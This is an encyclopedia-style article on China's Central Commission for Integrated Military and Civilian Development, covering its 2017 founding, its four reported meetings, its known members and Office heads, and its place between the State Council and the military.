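# China's Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development: founding, membership and structure

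## Why the Politburo created the commission in January 2017

The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (中央军民融合发展委员会) is a Chinese Communist Party body that directs the sharing of technology, industry and other resources between China's armed forces and its civilian economy. The Politburo, the party's leading body of about 25 members, created it on 22 January 2017 and made Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, its head. The commission publishes little about itself, so most of what outsiders know comes from short state-media reports and the careers of officials who have worked there.

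The commission oversees military-civil fusion, the policy of developing military and civilian technology, industry, people and infrastructure together instead of in two separate systems. *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* (Lafferty 2019), a chapter in a US National Defense University book, describes the older arrangement, in which military and defence institutions had their own resources, managers and technical standards and kept the rest of the country out. Under fusion, the army would buy ordinary goods from civilian suppliers, economic planners would take defence needs into account, and the state would stop paying a military institute and a civilian one to do the same research. Chinese analysts cited in the chapter claimed that over 80 percent of the technologies in leading powers' military equipment also have civilian uses, and doubted that the defence budget alone could pay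 for a modern army.

### The name

The commission's Chinese title has been translated into English in several ways. Two days after the founding, China Daily's *军民融合发展(jūnmín rónghé fāzhǎn)* (2017) translated the policy's name as "integrated military and civilian development", and official outlets have used that wording for the commission. They have been less consistent about the policy's name. The official English text of a speech Xi gave that June, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), uses "civil-military integration", while Xinhua's *President Xi urges deeper military-civilian integration* (2018) puts "military" first.

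Foreign specialists also use other English translations. CSET's translation of a government science plan, *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, uses "military-civil fusion", a term that also appears in the commission's common alternative title, Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission. China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration* uses "Central Civil–Military Integrated Development Commission".

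"Fusion" is probably a closer translation of the Chinese word *ronghe* than "integration". Lafferty notes that *ronghe* conveys a thorough merging and became standard after a party congress report in 2007. An older and weaker word, *jiehe* ("combination"), survives in the names of some earlier bodies. English writers often translate both as "integration", which hides the increased ambition.

### Two chains of command

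China's ministries answer to the State Council, the central government under the premier, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi also chairs. Besides commanding troops, the CMC manages the forces' personnel, equipment, funding and assets, according to South China Morning Post's *What is China's Central Military Commission and why is it so powerful?*, while the Ministry of National Defence exists mainly for diplomacy and public relations. *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) explains that the CMC expanded in January 2016, when it absorbed many functions of the PLA's four general departments and announced 15 departments, commissions and offices of its own.

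A civilian minister could ask a military laboratory to give outsiders access but could not order it to, and a general had no more authority over a civilian ministry.

The two chains meet in the party leadership. The party also steers state organs from the inside, through what CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls leading party members groups, but each group leads only the organ in which it sits. An instruction meant to bind both soldiers and civilian officials had to come from the top of the party, or from the State Council and the CMC acting jointly. For years China relied mostly on joint action.

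### Coordination among equals

Lafferty documents how badly this worked. Until 2017, the highest administrative office that dealt only with military-civil fusion was a department inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with no visible power to set or enforce policy. It was nominally supposed to bring military and civilian research institutions together, but those institutions answered to agencies that outranked it, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Commerce and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning ministry. In practice, the department passed on news of opportunities and introduced possible partners to each other.

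In 2010 the State Council and the CMC issued a weightier guideline on weapons research and production, which Lafferty calls the most authoritative document on the reforms for the 2011–2015 five-year plan. It went to every provincial government, the ministries, the People's Armed Police, the branches of the PLA, its four general departments, the military regions and several military academies. The guideline required "relevant departments" to write concrete policies and coordinate closely according to their division of responsibilities, but it did not specify that division. By one Chinese analyst's count, at least 20 institutions under the State Council and the CMC ended up with overall managerial responsibility.

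In 2012 the government set up a small group of senior officials from 23 military and civilian departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The group met every year, and members mostly described what their own departments were doing to support current priorities. That may have been useful, but the group could not settle disputes because all its members were at the same administrative level.

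A year-long inquiry sponsored by the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2012 and 2013 found that industries and departments were following separate strategies in different directions. Other Chinese analysts complained of duplicated investment and a great deal of waste, and specialists called for a national body with authority over the whole policy. Lafferty suggests that China had probably held back because the policy covered only part of each agency's work, and a super-agency with power over only that part looked unworkable.

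This diagnosis calls for some caution because it is largely the one that Chinese officials and analysts preferred. They blamed weak design at the top and poor understanding lower down. Lafferty suspects that incentives mattered too, since local officials often had good reasons to put local interests first. A new body at the top is a more obvious answer to weak design than to officials who understand the policy but would rather not carry it out.

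### From a speech to a decision, 2015 to 2017

Xi publicly discussed the coordination problem on 12 March 2015, when he met the PLA's delegates to the national legislature. He admitted that the strategy was still at a preliminary stage and that its problems included a lack of top-level coordination and lax implementation, according to Beijing Review's *Xi Calls for Closer Civil-Military Integration To Boost Army Combativeness* (2015). At the same meeting, he raised the policy to a national strategy.

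Sources disagree about the date of that promotion. China Daily puts it at the beginning of 2016. Lafferty writes that Xi announced the step in March 2015 and the Politburo ratified it a year later, which probably explains the disagreement.

In late October 2015, the party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 2016–2020 five-year plan. The passage on defence called for bodies to lead military-civil fusion at the national level and in every province, autonomous region and province-level municipality. The proposed national body was a clear forerunner of the commission, which the Politburo created about fifteen months later. The proposal did not specify whether the national body would belong to the party or the State Council, or who would run it.

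Two weeks later Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the CMC, promised in the *People's Daily* to break the "dualistic structure that isolates the military from the civilian". Xinhua's *China plans maritime, space projects in next five years* (2015) reports the article and the party's proposal to have a sound governing system, with policies, laws and plans, by 2020. The finished plan, *The 13th Five-Year Plan*, has a chapter on integrating military and civilian development.

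In 2016 the Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC jointly issued opinions on combining economic and defence development. A researcher at a naval institute, writing for Zhejiang Online (2016) that August, called them the first programme on the subject from all three since the founding of the People's Republic. The 2010 guideline had carried only the authority of the State Council and the CMC, so the 2016 opinions added the party's. China now had a strategy and a joint programme but nobody in charge of either, and the researcher listed the absence of unified planning and management at the top among the outstanding problems, along with the difficulty of turning agreement into action.

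### The announcement

The Politburo filled that gap by creating the commission on 22 January 2017, at a meeting that Xi chaired. The rest of the agenda was routine, as members heard a report on party groups in state organs that, CSIS explains, they receive every January. State media announced the new commission the same evening. Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) contains three main points.

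Xi Jinping would head the commission. Xinhua identified him as the party's general secretary, not as president or chairman of the Central Military Commission. The commission is a party organ, and "central" in its name refers to the party's Central Committee.

Journalists at the time saw Xi's appointment as chairman as another step in his accumulation of power. Quartz's *China's president Xi Jinping now has a dozen titles and counting* (2017) listed twelve posts and argued that he had sidelined other leaders, including the premier, Li Keqiang. That may well be part of the explanation, but the need for coordination was also a reason to choose Xi, because he led both the party and the CMC, while the premier has no command over the army. Specialists had also been asking for a national body for years, and the party had promised one in 2015.

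The commission's task is "decision-making, deliberation and coordination of major issues" in the field. Its members can settle policy questions, discuss proposals before a decision is made, and align the work of separate agencies. The word "major" implies that routine business stays with the ministries and the CMC's departments. The wording does not give the commission a budget, control over appointments or the right to sign contracts.

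Xinhua's *Xi Jinping to Lead National Security Commission* (2014) shows that the Politburo had used almost the same formula for the party's national security commission three years earlier. By 2025 the party was writing general rules for its "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating" institutions. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), the Politburo wanted these bodies to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, and to avoid taking over the functions of others. Xinhua did not list the institutions concerned, and rules from 2025 are weak evidence of what the Politburo meant in 2017. But they fit the modest reading of the three functions, in which the commission directs other agencies without replacing them.

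The commission reports to the Politburo and to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, which then had seven members. It does not report to the State Council or the CMC. This is the largest formal difference from the 2012 group, which a single ministry had led. The reporting line is a weaker check on the commission because Xi also leads both bodies that receive its reports.

Some online sources say the commission was founded in February 2014 and name a cybersecurity group as its predecessor. That date contradicts the announcement and appears to belong to the party's internet policy group, which Xi took charge of that month. Quartz lists that group separately from the commission.

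### What the Politburo left out

Xinhua's 2017 announcement named no member of the new commission except Xi. It did not explain the commission's responsibilities or mention a permanent office, a timetable of meetings or the provincial bodies that the party had proposed in 2015. The vice-chairmen's names appeared in press coverage of the first plenary meeting, in June. In 2014, by contrast, the Politburo had announced the security commission's two deputy heads together with its chairman, and Xi had already published an explanation of that body's responsibilities.

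Outside observers suggested several purposes that do not appear in the Politburo's decision. South China Morning Post's *Chinese president takes on new role to spearhead civilian-military tech transfer* said the commission was meant to put military technology to civilian use and draw civilian firms into the arms industry. Li Mingjiang, a regional security expert in Singapore, expected it to help move some of the military's assets out of military control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi Jinping to Lead New Agency Integrating China's Military, Civilian Resources* (2017). *China's Joint Military and Civilian Development*, a journal article, attributes to Xi the hope of building defence manufacturers on the scale of Lockheed Martin and Boeing. These are reasonable guesses about the policy, and the first matches what the commission later discussed.

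Most importantly, the announcement did not specify whether the commission's decisions bind ministries and CMC departments, or what happens if one of them delays carrying out a decision. It also gave no procedure for resolving disputes between the civilian and military sides, the kind of dispute the 2012 group had been unable to settle.

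## What official reports of its meetings show

State media have reported four meetings of the full commission, the first in June 2017 and the last in October 2018. Xi chaired all four. No report of a fifth had been found by early December 2026, so almost everything outsiders know about the commission's decisions dates from its first two years.

### Four meetings in sixteen months

The first meeting, on 20 June 2017, dealt mostly with setting up. Zhao (2017), in *Call to merge civil and military work*, reports that the commission adopted working rules for itself and for its general office (the Office, the permanent staff that handles its daily work), a plan of near-term tasks, and a guideline on creating local bodies for military-civil fusion. Zhao, a China Daily reporter, took this to mean that the commission and the Office were ready to start work after several months of organising. Any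 written procedure for settling disputes between ministries and the military would most likely be in the working rules, but Zhao does not give their contents.

In his speech, Xi named as priorities infrastructure, the defence science industry, weapons procurement, training, the outsourcing of military support services and mobilisation for national defence, all areas where he saw great potential. He also wanted more joint development at sea, in outer space and cyberspace, and in biology and new energy, according to CGTN's *China names key areas of military-civilian integration* (2017). According to the main points of the speech, which China Daily published in English, Xi also told the provinces to speed up work on their own leading offices, asked for strict supervision and assessment of results, and urged officials to challenge vested interests. He said problems that crossed departments, sectors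 and regions needed "effective coordination", but did not explain who would make the final decision.

China Policy lists four documents that the commission adopted at its meeting on 22 September 2017. Two concerned defence science and industry: a five-year plan for 2016–2020 and a set of opinions on military-civil fusion in the sector. The third covered military logistics up to 2020, and the fourth was a draft set of rules for building defence requirements into civilian economic projects. According to the statement after the meeting, reported in Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017), the army had to abandon "the traditional mindset of building a closed logistics system" and use its storage, medical and rescue services to help the public.

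The opinions on the defence industry are one of the few documents that outsiders can follow beyond the meeting. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, reports that the authorities issued opinions with nearly the same title in November 2017. The two seem very likely to be the same text, in which case it took about two months to get from the commission to the agencies that had to carry it out.

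The third meeting, on 2 March 2018, was the first since the October 2017 party congress, which opened a new five-year term. The commission adopted a general guideline on military-civil fusion, a work plan for 2018, and a plan for "innovation demonstration zones", where officials would try out ways around institutional obstacles, along with a list of the zones. Xinhua's *Xi stresses military-civilian integration in new era* (2018) reports that members also called for breakthroughs in arms procurement, the pricing of military products and tax. Private companies weigh these terms when deciding whether to sell to the army. *Civil-military integration will deepen* (Zhao, 2018) adds that the commission wanted to clear the way for state-owned arms makers to pass technology to private firms. Zhao also noted, in almost the same words as the report of the first meeting, that state-owned contractors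 still dominated the development and production of the PLA's weapons.

The fourth and last known meeting took place on 15 October 2018. The commission adopted one document, a guideline on strengthening the rule of law in military-civil fusion, and asked for legislation covering all the main areas as soon as possible. Xinhua's English report mentions competitive procurement and a larger share for private firms. According to the more specific Chinese report from Xinhua (2018), officials were to cut the number of approvals sharply and simplify payments, tax refunds and the licensing of suppliers. Two weeks later Han Zheng, a vice-premier and one of the commission's deputy heads, told a national symposium that Party committees and governments at every level should treat the policy as a major political responsibility, according to China's State Council (2018). Some of the symposium's instructions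 closely match those of the October meeting, but it was a follow-up event and does not count as a fifth plenary.

The commission called for lower barriers to outside suppliers at all four meetings. Party language is repetitive, so this proves little by itself. But by October 2018 the commission had moved from general appeals for openness to the handling of tax refunds, which suggests that the earlier appeals had not been enough.

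### Two "second" meetings

Xinhua called both the September 2017 and October 2018 meetings the commission's second session, apparently because the count restarts with each party term. Speaking to military delegates in March 2018, Xi said that the "19th" commission had just held its first plenary session, according to CGTN's *President Xi joins discussion of delegation of PLA and armed police*. The number refers to the 19th Central Committee, which took office in October 2017. Zhao did not restart the count and called that session the commission's third. The restart rule is inferred from only one change of term, but if it holds, any meetings after the party congress of October 2022 would have been numbered from one again.

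### How much a meeting report contains

The reports are good evidence of dates, Xi's attendance, document titles and what the leadership wanted officials to hear. For most documents, they give only the title. They record no debate, so a reader cannot tell whether a minister objected to a draft, whether the military side won an exemption, or whether members had settled everything before the meeting.

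Xinhua's summaries of leaders' speeches can also omit important military content. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* gives an example from July 2013, when Xi spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power. Nothing in Xinhua's summary pointed to a naval side to the strategy, but Xi had called for faster modernisation of the navy in the full speech, which staff at Xiamen University later put online by mistake. If editors treat the commission's meetings the same way, the absence of a military subject from a report is weak evidence that members did not discuss it.

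Notices from other agencies occasionally show what an unpublished document led to. In 2018 the Office, the CMC's Equipment Development Department, several ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences planned an exhibition in Beijing of technology for the army from private firms and research institutes. Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *关于征集“第四届军民融合发展高技术装备成果展览暨论坛活动”参展项目的通知* (2018), the call for exhibits, presents the event as a way of carrying out both the CMC's and the commission's work priorities for the year. The commission's 2018 work plan therefore reached other agencies, which organised the exhibition in its name. This is limited evidence of the plan's influence, since nobody had to give up money or authority to hold the exhibition.

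### The record after October 2018

China Daily's *Xi's views on the armed forces*, a collection published in July 2019, quotes only the October meeting under the heading of military-civilian integration and includes no later statement by Xi. Neither state media nor the foreign specialists who follow the policy appear to have reported a later meeting.

The commission may have continued to meet without public reports. Trivium China (2025) reports that the party's reform commission, which it considers the party's most important policymaking body, had seemed inactive for more than a year. Then, in September 2025, a party history institute revealed that the reform commission had held at least one meeting in secret. The party could do the same with a commission whose work is partly military.

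The party did not abolish the commission either. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* found public references to the Office as late as 2022. According to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023), He Kun, a specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, said in May 2023 that the commission was responsible for "top-level design", coordination and supervision.

The main public planning documents are less helpful. Neither the five-year plan that began in 2021 nor the plan that the government issued in March 2026 contains the term "military-civil fusion" (军民融合), and Xi's report to the 2022 party congress dropped it. Because the term is part of the commission's Chinese name, none of these documents mentions the commission by its full name. The party's charter, which the same congress revised, still includes military-civil fusion as one of seven national development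 strategies (Jamestown Foundation, 2025).

### A new phrase in official language

As "military-civil fusion" disappeared, the phrase "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) took its place. Roughly, it means pooling the country's civilian, military and security resources so that the leadership can direct them towards the same national goals. Cheung, a political scientist in California who studies China's defence industry, calls the idea a bigger and bolder successor to military-civil fusion.

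Xi used the phrase at the commission's first meeting, in June 2017, for something that military-civil fusion would build. He linked the two again at the party congress that October, as War on the Rocks points out, and the organisers of the 2018 exhibition combined them in their theme. A party plenum also linked them as late as October 2019, according to 刘's *全面理解和把握习近平关于推动军民融合深度发展重要论述*. Kania (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, likewise treats the integrated system as the objective of fusion. This evidence suggests that the party stopped naming fusion but kept naming its objective, rather than replacing one policy with another, though that objective may well have grown since.

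The older term faded over about two years. The premier's annual report to the legislature included it from 2014 to 2019. Ho noted its absence the following year in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* The 2019 defence white paper contained one passing reference, translated in the official English version as "aligning civil and military endeavors".

By October 2022 the newer phrase appeared on its own. The defence passage of Xi's congress report, quoted in *中共軍民融合概況* (Ding and Tang 2023), called for consolidating the integrated system, aligning military and civilian policies and sharing resources. On 8 March 2023 Xi spoke to military delegates on the subject. Cheung found that the phrase appeared in four major Chinese news outlets and on the defence ministry's website fewer than 20 times a year on average from 2017 to 2021, then 127 times in the first nine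 months of 2023. Coverage of Xi's speech probably accounts for much of that increase. But his priorities were familiar from 2017 and included joint innovation, the defence industry, infrastructure and closer coordination between economic and defence planning.

The word "fusion" (*ronghe*) has not entirely disappeared from official use. In November 2026 the party's propaganda department and the CMC's mobilisation department issued a plan for national defence education up to 2030. According to 央广网's *中央宣传部、中央军委国防动员部联合印发* (2026), one of its goals is progress in the fusion of "military and local" resources (军地资源融合), where "military and local" replaces the earlier "military-civil".

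### Why the commission went quiet

Many foreign specialists think Beijing hid the policy because of American pressure. US officials had begun to cite military-civil fusion as a reason to distrust Chinese companies and researchers. The Trump administration used it to justify visa restrictions in May 2020 and limits on investment that November. "We made it radioactive," Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China (2024). Cheung writes that the Chinese authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism grew.

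There is other evidence of concealment. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* describes a laboratory in Qingdao, founded in 2016 by a civilian marine institute and the navy's submarine academy, that originally had "Maritime MCF" in its name. It later took a blander name but continued military-related research. Guangdong province's plan of January 2021 has almost nothing on the policy in its main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming five-year plan for military-civil fusion, which the province never published. The article concludes that a secret national plan "almost certainly" exists. One appendix is limited evidence for so firm a conclusion, although a province would be unlikely to write such a plan entirely on its own initiative.

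Concealment explains why officials stopped using the policy's name better than it explains why they stopped reporting the commission's meetings. The gaps between the four known meetings were about three, five and seven months, so a fifth would have been due by the summer of 2019. The premier had just used the name in his annual report, and the party would use it again in October. Officials were still naming the policy in public, yet they reported no meeting. Perhaps the leadership decided to hide the commission's business before it hid the name, but nobody has produced direct evidence of that.

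Alternatively, the commission may simply have finished the work that required Xi to attend. Its first three meetings produced rules, plans and lists of zones. The fourth produced one guideline and repeated calls for implementation, a job that passed to party committees and governments at Han's symposium. After that, the Office could have handled most business by circulating papers. The 2018 work plan complicates this explanation because it looks like the first of an annual series. Someone presumably had to approve the plans for 2019 and later years, and no public report explains who did or how.

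The third explanation, that Xi lost interest, has the least support, at least with regard to the policy itself. Defense One's *China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) argued that the policy was growing stronger even as its name disappeared. In an article on Xi's March 2025 meeting with military delegates, the Jamestown Foundation found him pressing for civil-military coordination with unusual urgency, and took this as a sign of persistent obstacles. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, an August 2026 study of the chip industry, treats the strategy as current and its management as increasingly centralised.

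The commission could have lost influence even while the policy remained a priority. In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose field overlaps with much of what the older commission discussed in 2017 and 2018. But Cheung expects the two to lead the work together. He Kun's description of the older commission as the designer and supervisor of the integrated system also appeared two months after the new one was founded.

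## Who has sat on the commission and run its Office

Xi was the only member the Politburo named when it created the commission, and no complete official list has turned up since. 文汇报 (2017), a Shanghai daily, printed a chronology of Xi's first five years two days before the October 2017 party congress, and its entry on the founding gives only his name. Outsiders know the other members from news reports, television footage and scattered career information. The names matter because they are among the few signs of the commission's standing that outsiders can still follow after its last reported meeting.

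### The 2017 line-up

Xinhua's report of the first plenary meeting, in June 2017, named three deputy heads: the premier, Li Keqiang; Liu Yunshan, the senior secretary of the party's Secretariat, which handles the leadership's daily party business; and Zhang Gaoli, a vice-premier. Xinhua's report of the September meeting, carried by 文汇报 (2017), gives Xi and the three deputies the same titles. All four also sat on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, so most of the people who received the commission's reports were also members of the commission.

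The identities of the ordinary members are less certain. State television showed the June meeting, and *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*, a summary by the Indian think tank CCAS, lists the members viewers could recognise. It counts six Politburo members but names only five, because a name is missing after the words "Xi's top adviser". The sixth is very probably Wang Huning, who then ran the party's policy research office.

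| Name | Post in June 2017 | Role on the commission | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party general secretary, CMC chairman | Head | Xinhua, in 文汇报 |
| Li Keqiang | Premier | Deputy head | Xinhua, in 文汇报 |
| Liu Yunshan | Senior secretary of the party Secretariat | Deputy head | Xinhua, in 文汇报 |
| Zhang Gaoli | Vice-premier for the economy | Deputy head, director of the Office | Xinhua, in 文汇报; South China Morning Post for the Office |
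| Ma Kai | Vice-premier | Member | Television footage, in CCAS |
| Meng Jianzhu | Head of the party's law-enforcement commission | Member | Television footage, in CCAS |
| Li Zhanshu | Director of the party's General Office | Member | Television footage, in CCAS |
| Xu Qiliang | CMC vice-chairman | Member | Television footage, in CCAS |
| Fan Changlong | CMC vice-chairman | Member | Television footage, in CCAS |
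| Wang Huning (probable) | Head of the party's policy research office | Member | Inferred from the gap in CCAS |

The table is probably incomplete. On 21 June 2017, a Chinese news site on military-civil fusion said in a headline that twelve "central leaders" held posts in the new body, two more than the table lists. Chinese writers normally reserve that phrase for people well above the rank of minister, so any ministers or heads of CMC departments would be in addition to the twelve.

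Footage is also imperfect evidence of membership, because Party meetings often include people who do not belong to the body that is meeting. When the Central Committee met in October 2026, for example, departmental officials, experts and scholars attended without a vote, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The two CMC vice-chairmen were almost certainly full members in 2017, since a body meant to direct soldiers as well as ministries would make little sense without them. The case for Meng's membership is weaker because his field was the police and the courts.

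### Zhang Gaoli's second job

Zhang was also director of the Office, which surprised people who follow Chinese politics. Choi wrote in the South China Morning Post report *In unusual move, Xi appoints top party leader to lead daily affairs* that such jobs usually go to a state councillor (a rank just below vice-premier) or an ordinary Politburo member. Zhang ranked seventh on the Standing Committee, whose members do not normally manage the daily business of another body.

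Zhang's seniority explains his appointment better than his responsibility for the economy does. Some analysts said that breaking down the barriers between the army and the industrial corporations required somebody very senior. Unlike anyone in the 2012 coordination group, Zhang outranked every minister and, in the party, both CMC vice-chairmen. Xu Guangyu, a former vice-president of a PLA defence institute whom CCAS quotes, thought Zhang suited the job because he was the vice-premier in charge of the economy. That explains the choice of a vice-premier, but Ma Kai was also a vice-premier on the commission and held the more usual rank.

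His rank did not give him command over the generals, who still answered to Xi. He also had little time to use it, because he left the Standing Committee four months after the commission's first meeting. Online lists differ on whether he stopped running the Office then or in 2018, and no announcement confirms either date.

### The second term

The October 2017 congress removed half of the people in the table from the Politburo. Liu Yunshan, Zhang Gaoli, Ma Kai, Meng Jianzhu and Fan Changlong are all missing from the new membership reproduced in *中共十九大一中全會軍委會改組之研究*, a study of the reshuffled CMC by two Taiwanese officers, 郭晃男 and 陳津萍. When the commission met in March 2018, its deputy heads were Li Keqiang, Wang Huning and Han Zheng. Some lists date Wang's and Han's terms from 25 October 2017, but that is just the day the new Politburo took office. Han also became director of the Office, so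 the arrangement that had looked odd under Zhang continued.

Across the two terms, each deputy's seat seems to have gone with a particular post. Li Keqiang was premier throughout, Wang replaced Liu in the Secretariat, and Han replaced Zhang as the senior vice-premier.

Li Zhanshu's career supports this reading. In October 2017 he rose to third place in the Standing Committee, above both Wang and Han, but he did not become a deputy head. He had left the party's General Office and was moving to the legislature, and high rank alone was evidently not enough for a deputy's seat.

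The ordinary seats are harder to judge because the members' names are known only from the 2017 footage. Both CMC vice-chairmen were members, which suggests that their seats came with the post. Li Zhanshu, Meng and Ma may also have been members because of the offices they held, but it is impossible to tell from one term whether they were chosen for their offices or as individuals.

### No confirmed deputies after 2022

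Li Keqiang and Han both left the Standing Committee in October 2022. Online reference pages now list Li Qiang, who became premier in March 2023, and Wang Huning as the deputy heads. They cite a report of the March 2018 meeting, when Li Qiang was still running Shanghai, so it cannot show that he joined the commission five years later. No first-hand source naming any deputy head in the current term had turned up by early December 2026. The evidence for Xi's position also comes from the older reports, although nothing suggests that anyone has replaced him.

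If the seats still follow posts, the deputies should now be Li Qiang as premier, Cai Qi as senior secretary of the Secretariat and Ding Xuexiang as senior vice-premier. Li Qiang is therefore a good guess even without a source. Wang is less certain, because Cai replaced him at the Secretariat in 2022 and he moved to head the national advisory body. He may have kept his seat because he had dealt with the commission for years, but more likely whoever compiled the list carried his name over from 2018.

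Han's successor as director of the Office is also unknown. Ding Xuexiang would fit the precedent of Zhang and Han. Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier in charge of industry, would fit the subject better. According to *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* (Ding and Tang, 2024), he spent more than twenty years in the weapons industry. But he is not on the Standing Committee, so appointing him would have lowered the rank of the job. One online page calls Shao Xinyu the director but further down lists him as executive deputy director, which is much more plausible.

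### The officials below the director

A Standing Committee member with a vice-premier's workload could not have spent much time at the Office. The executive deputy director, the minister-level official just below, presumably did most of the managing. Three men are known or reported to have held this post.

Jin Zhuanglong was the first to run the Office, from 2017 until July 2022, when he left to become minister of industry and information technology. Ding and Tang record that he studied at Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and worked in the aerospace sector from 1987 to 2004. The earliest evidence of him at the Office that online references cite is an August 2017 notice from a state engineering consultancy after one of its managers attended a meeting there.

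Lei Fanpei reportedly succeeded Jin in July 2022. Lei had also come from aerospace, where he worked for about three decades, and both men had served as deputies to Zhang Qingwei at different times. The evidence for Lei's appointment is thin. A Hong Kong news site wrote about it that August, but Ding and Tang relied on the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party, and found no formal announcement in state media. They did find state-media reports that still listed Lei among officials of ministerial rank, which is consistent with the appointment but does not confirm it.

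Shao Xinyu had taken over by April 2025, when state television showed him at a party conference on relations with neighbouring countries. He is an engineer who spent most of his career at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and then became a vice-minister of science and technology. Both his predecessors rose through state defence companies. The change to a scientist may have been deliberate, perhaps connected with the party's new science commission, but one appointment is not enough to show this.

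Shao was still in the post in mid-2026. *两中将出席党庆与上将并排而坐* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on seating at the party's anniversary events, identifies him as executive deputy director. It places him next to a former vice-foreign minister and in the same row as the secretary-general of the party's law-enforcement commission. The report shows a working head of the Office appearing in public four years after the last official references that *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* found.

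Even less is known about the ordinary deputy directors. Online lists include Sun Shaocheng and then Pei Jinjia, who succeeded him as minister of veterans affairs, which suggests that this is another seat tied to a post. They also include Wang Shunian, an NDRC official, but give no usable source for any of the three. China Eastern Airlines mentioned a fourth deputy director, Yin Weijun, in a notice about its stand at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024.

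### The case against Jin Zhuanglong

Jin is the only former executive deputy director known to have been officially punished. C114 (2026), a Chinese telecoms news outlet, reported that on 29 October 2026 the Central Committee approved a disciplinary report on his "serious violations of discipline and law" and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him from the party. The next day, the leaders of his former ministry declared their full support for the decision and told staff to learn from the case, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026).

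These notices identify Jin as a former minister and former Central Committee member. They do not mention his five years at the Office or describe his offences, so it is unclear from them whether the offences were related to military-civil fusion. News searches found no official action against Lei.

Jin was one of 33 former senior officials expelled at the plenum, according to Коммерсантъ's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026), a Russian newspaper report drawing on Reuters and NBC. Another was Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member who had also risen through the aerospace industry. Two years earlier, Ding and Tang had counted 21 Central Committee members with defence-industry backgrounds across two terms, including Jin, Lei and Ma, and suggested that they might grow into a faction. That now looks less likely, and a career in the arms companies is no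 longer such an obvious qualification for running the Office.

### The military seats after the CMC purge

If the two military seats go to the CMC vice-chairmen, three more generals should have held them. Zhang Youxia replaced Fan as vice-chairman in October 2017, He Weidong replaced Xu in 2022, and Zhang Shengmin replaced He in October 2025, after the party had expelled He. Their membership of the commission is an inference from the 2017 footage, and no available source names any of the three as a member.

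Zhang Youxia fell from power in January 2026. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that on 21 September the Politburo approved his expulsion from the party, along with that of Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Investigators accused both men of disloyalty, forming cliques, and taking very large bribes in return for promotions. The statement does not mention the commission or sharing technology with civilian industry, so it gives no basis for treating the case as a verdict on either.

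Zhang Youxia's expulsion means he can no longer hold any party seat, including one on the commission if he ever had it. In July that left Zhang Shengmin as the only CMC vice-chairman, and he was also running the CMC's discipline commission. Kou Chien-wen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Lianhe Zaobao that this was a heavy load for one man. The newspaper counted only four full generals in the PLA at the time, with lieutenant generals standing in as heads of the Joint Staff and Political Work departments. The military side of the commission was therefore probably short of senior people, although the party could have given the seats to less senior officers without announcing it.

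Liu's removal is even harder to connect with the commission, because he was an ordinary CMC member and nothing in the 2017 footage suggests that such members had seats on it. Xi chairs both bodies, so losing a vice-chairman did not end the formal link between them.

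## How it relates to the State Council, the military and the provinces

The commission has no factories, laboratories or troops, and no known staff outside the Office. Ministries still approve projects, CMC departments buy weapons and local governments hand out subsidies. The commission therefore depends on organisations with other day-to-day superiors to carry out its decisions.

### How the commission gives instructions

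Other party commissions work in a similar way. In March 2018 the party created commissions for the rule of law and for auditing. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) describes each as a "decision-making and coordinating body" and places the rule of law commission's office in the Ministry of Justice and the auditing commission's office in the National Audit Office. Senior party leaders set policy, and the host agency supplies staff and expertise.

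The military-civil fusion Office seems more independent, since it has its own minister-level official and no ministry officially hosts it. Having a single ministry as host would have been awkward because the Office also has to deal with the army.

According to Lafferty, the commission was supposed to make possible a division of labour among government bodies. Those at the top decide policy, inter-ministerial groups allow departments to consult each other, the departments responsible for military-civil fusion take the lead, and other departments manage their own parts of the work. The Office's job is to prepare the decisions and coordinate the agencies afterwards.

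In the few cases that outsiders can check, formal orders were issued in the names of bodies other than the commission. Ito, a researcher at the Japan Forum on International Relations, reports in *国家戦略としての「軍民融合」の現在* (2026) that the general offices of the Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC jointly issued a notice in February 2018 on sorting out existing rules and documents about military-civil fusion. Because all three offices issued the notice, neither a ministry nor a CMC department could object that it came from the wrong chain of command.

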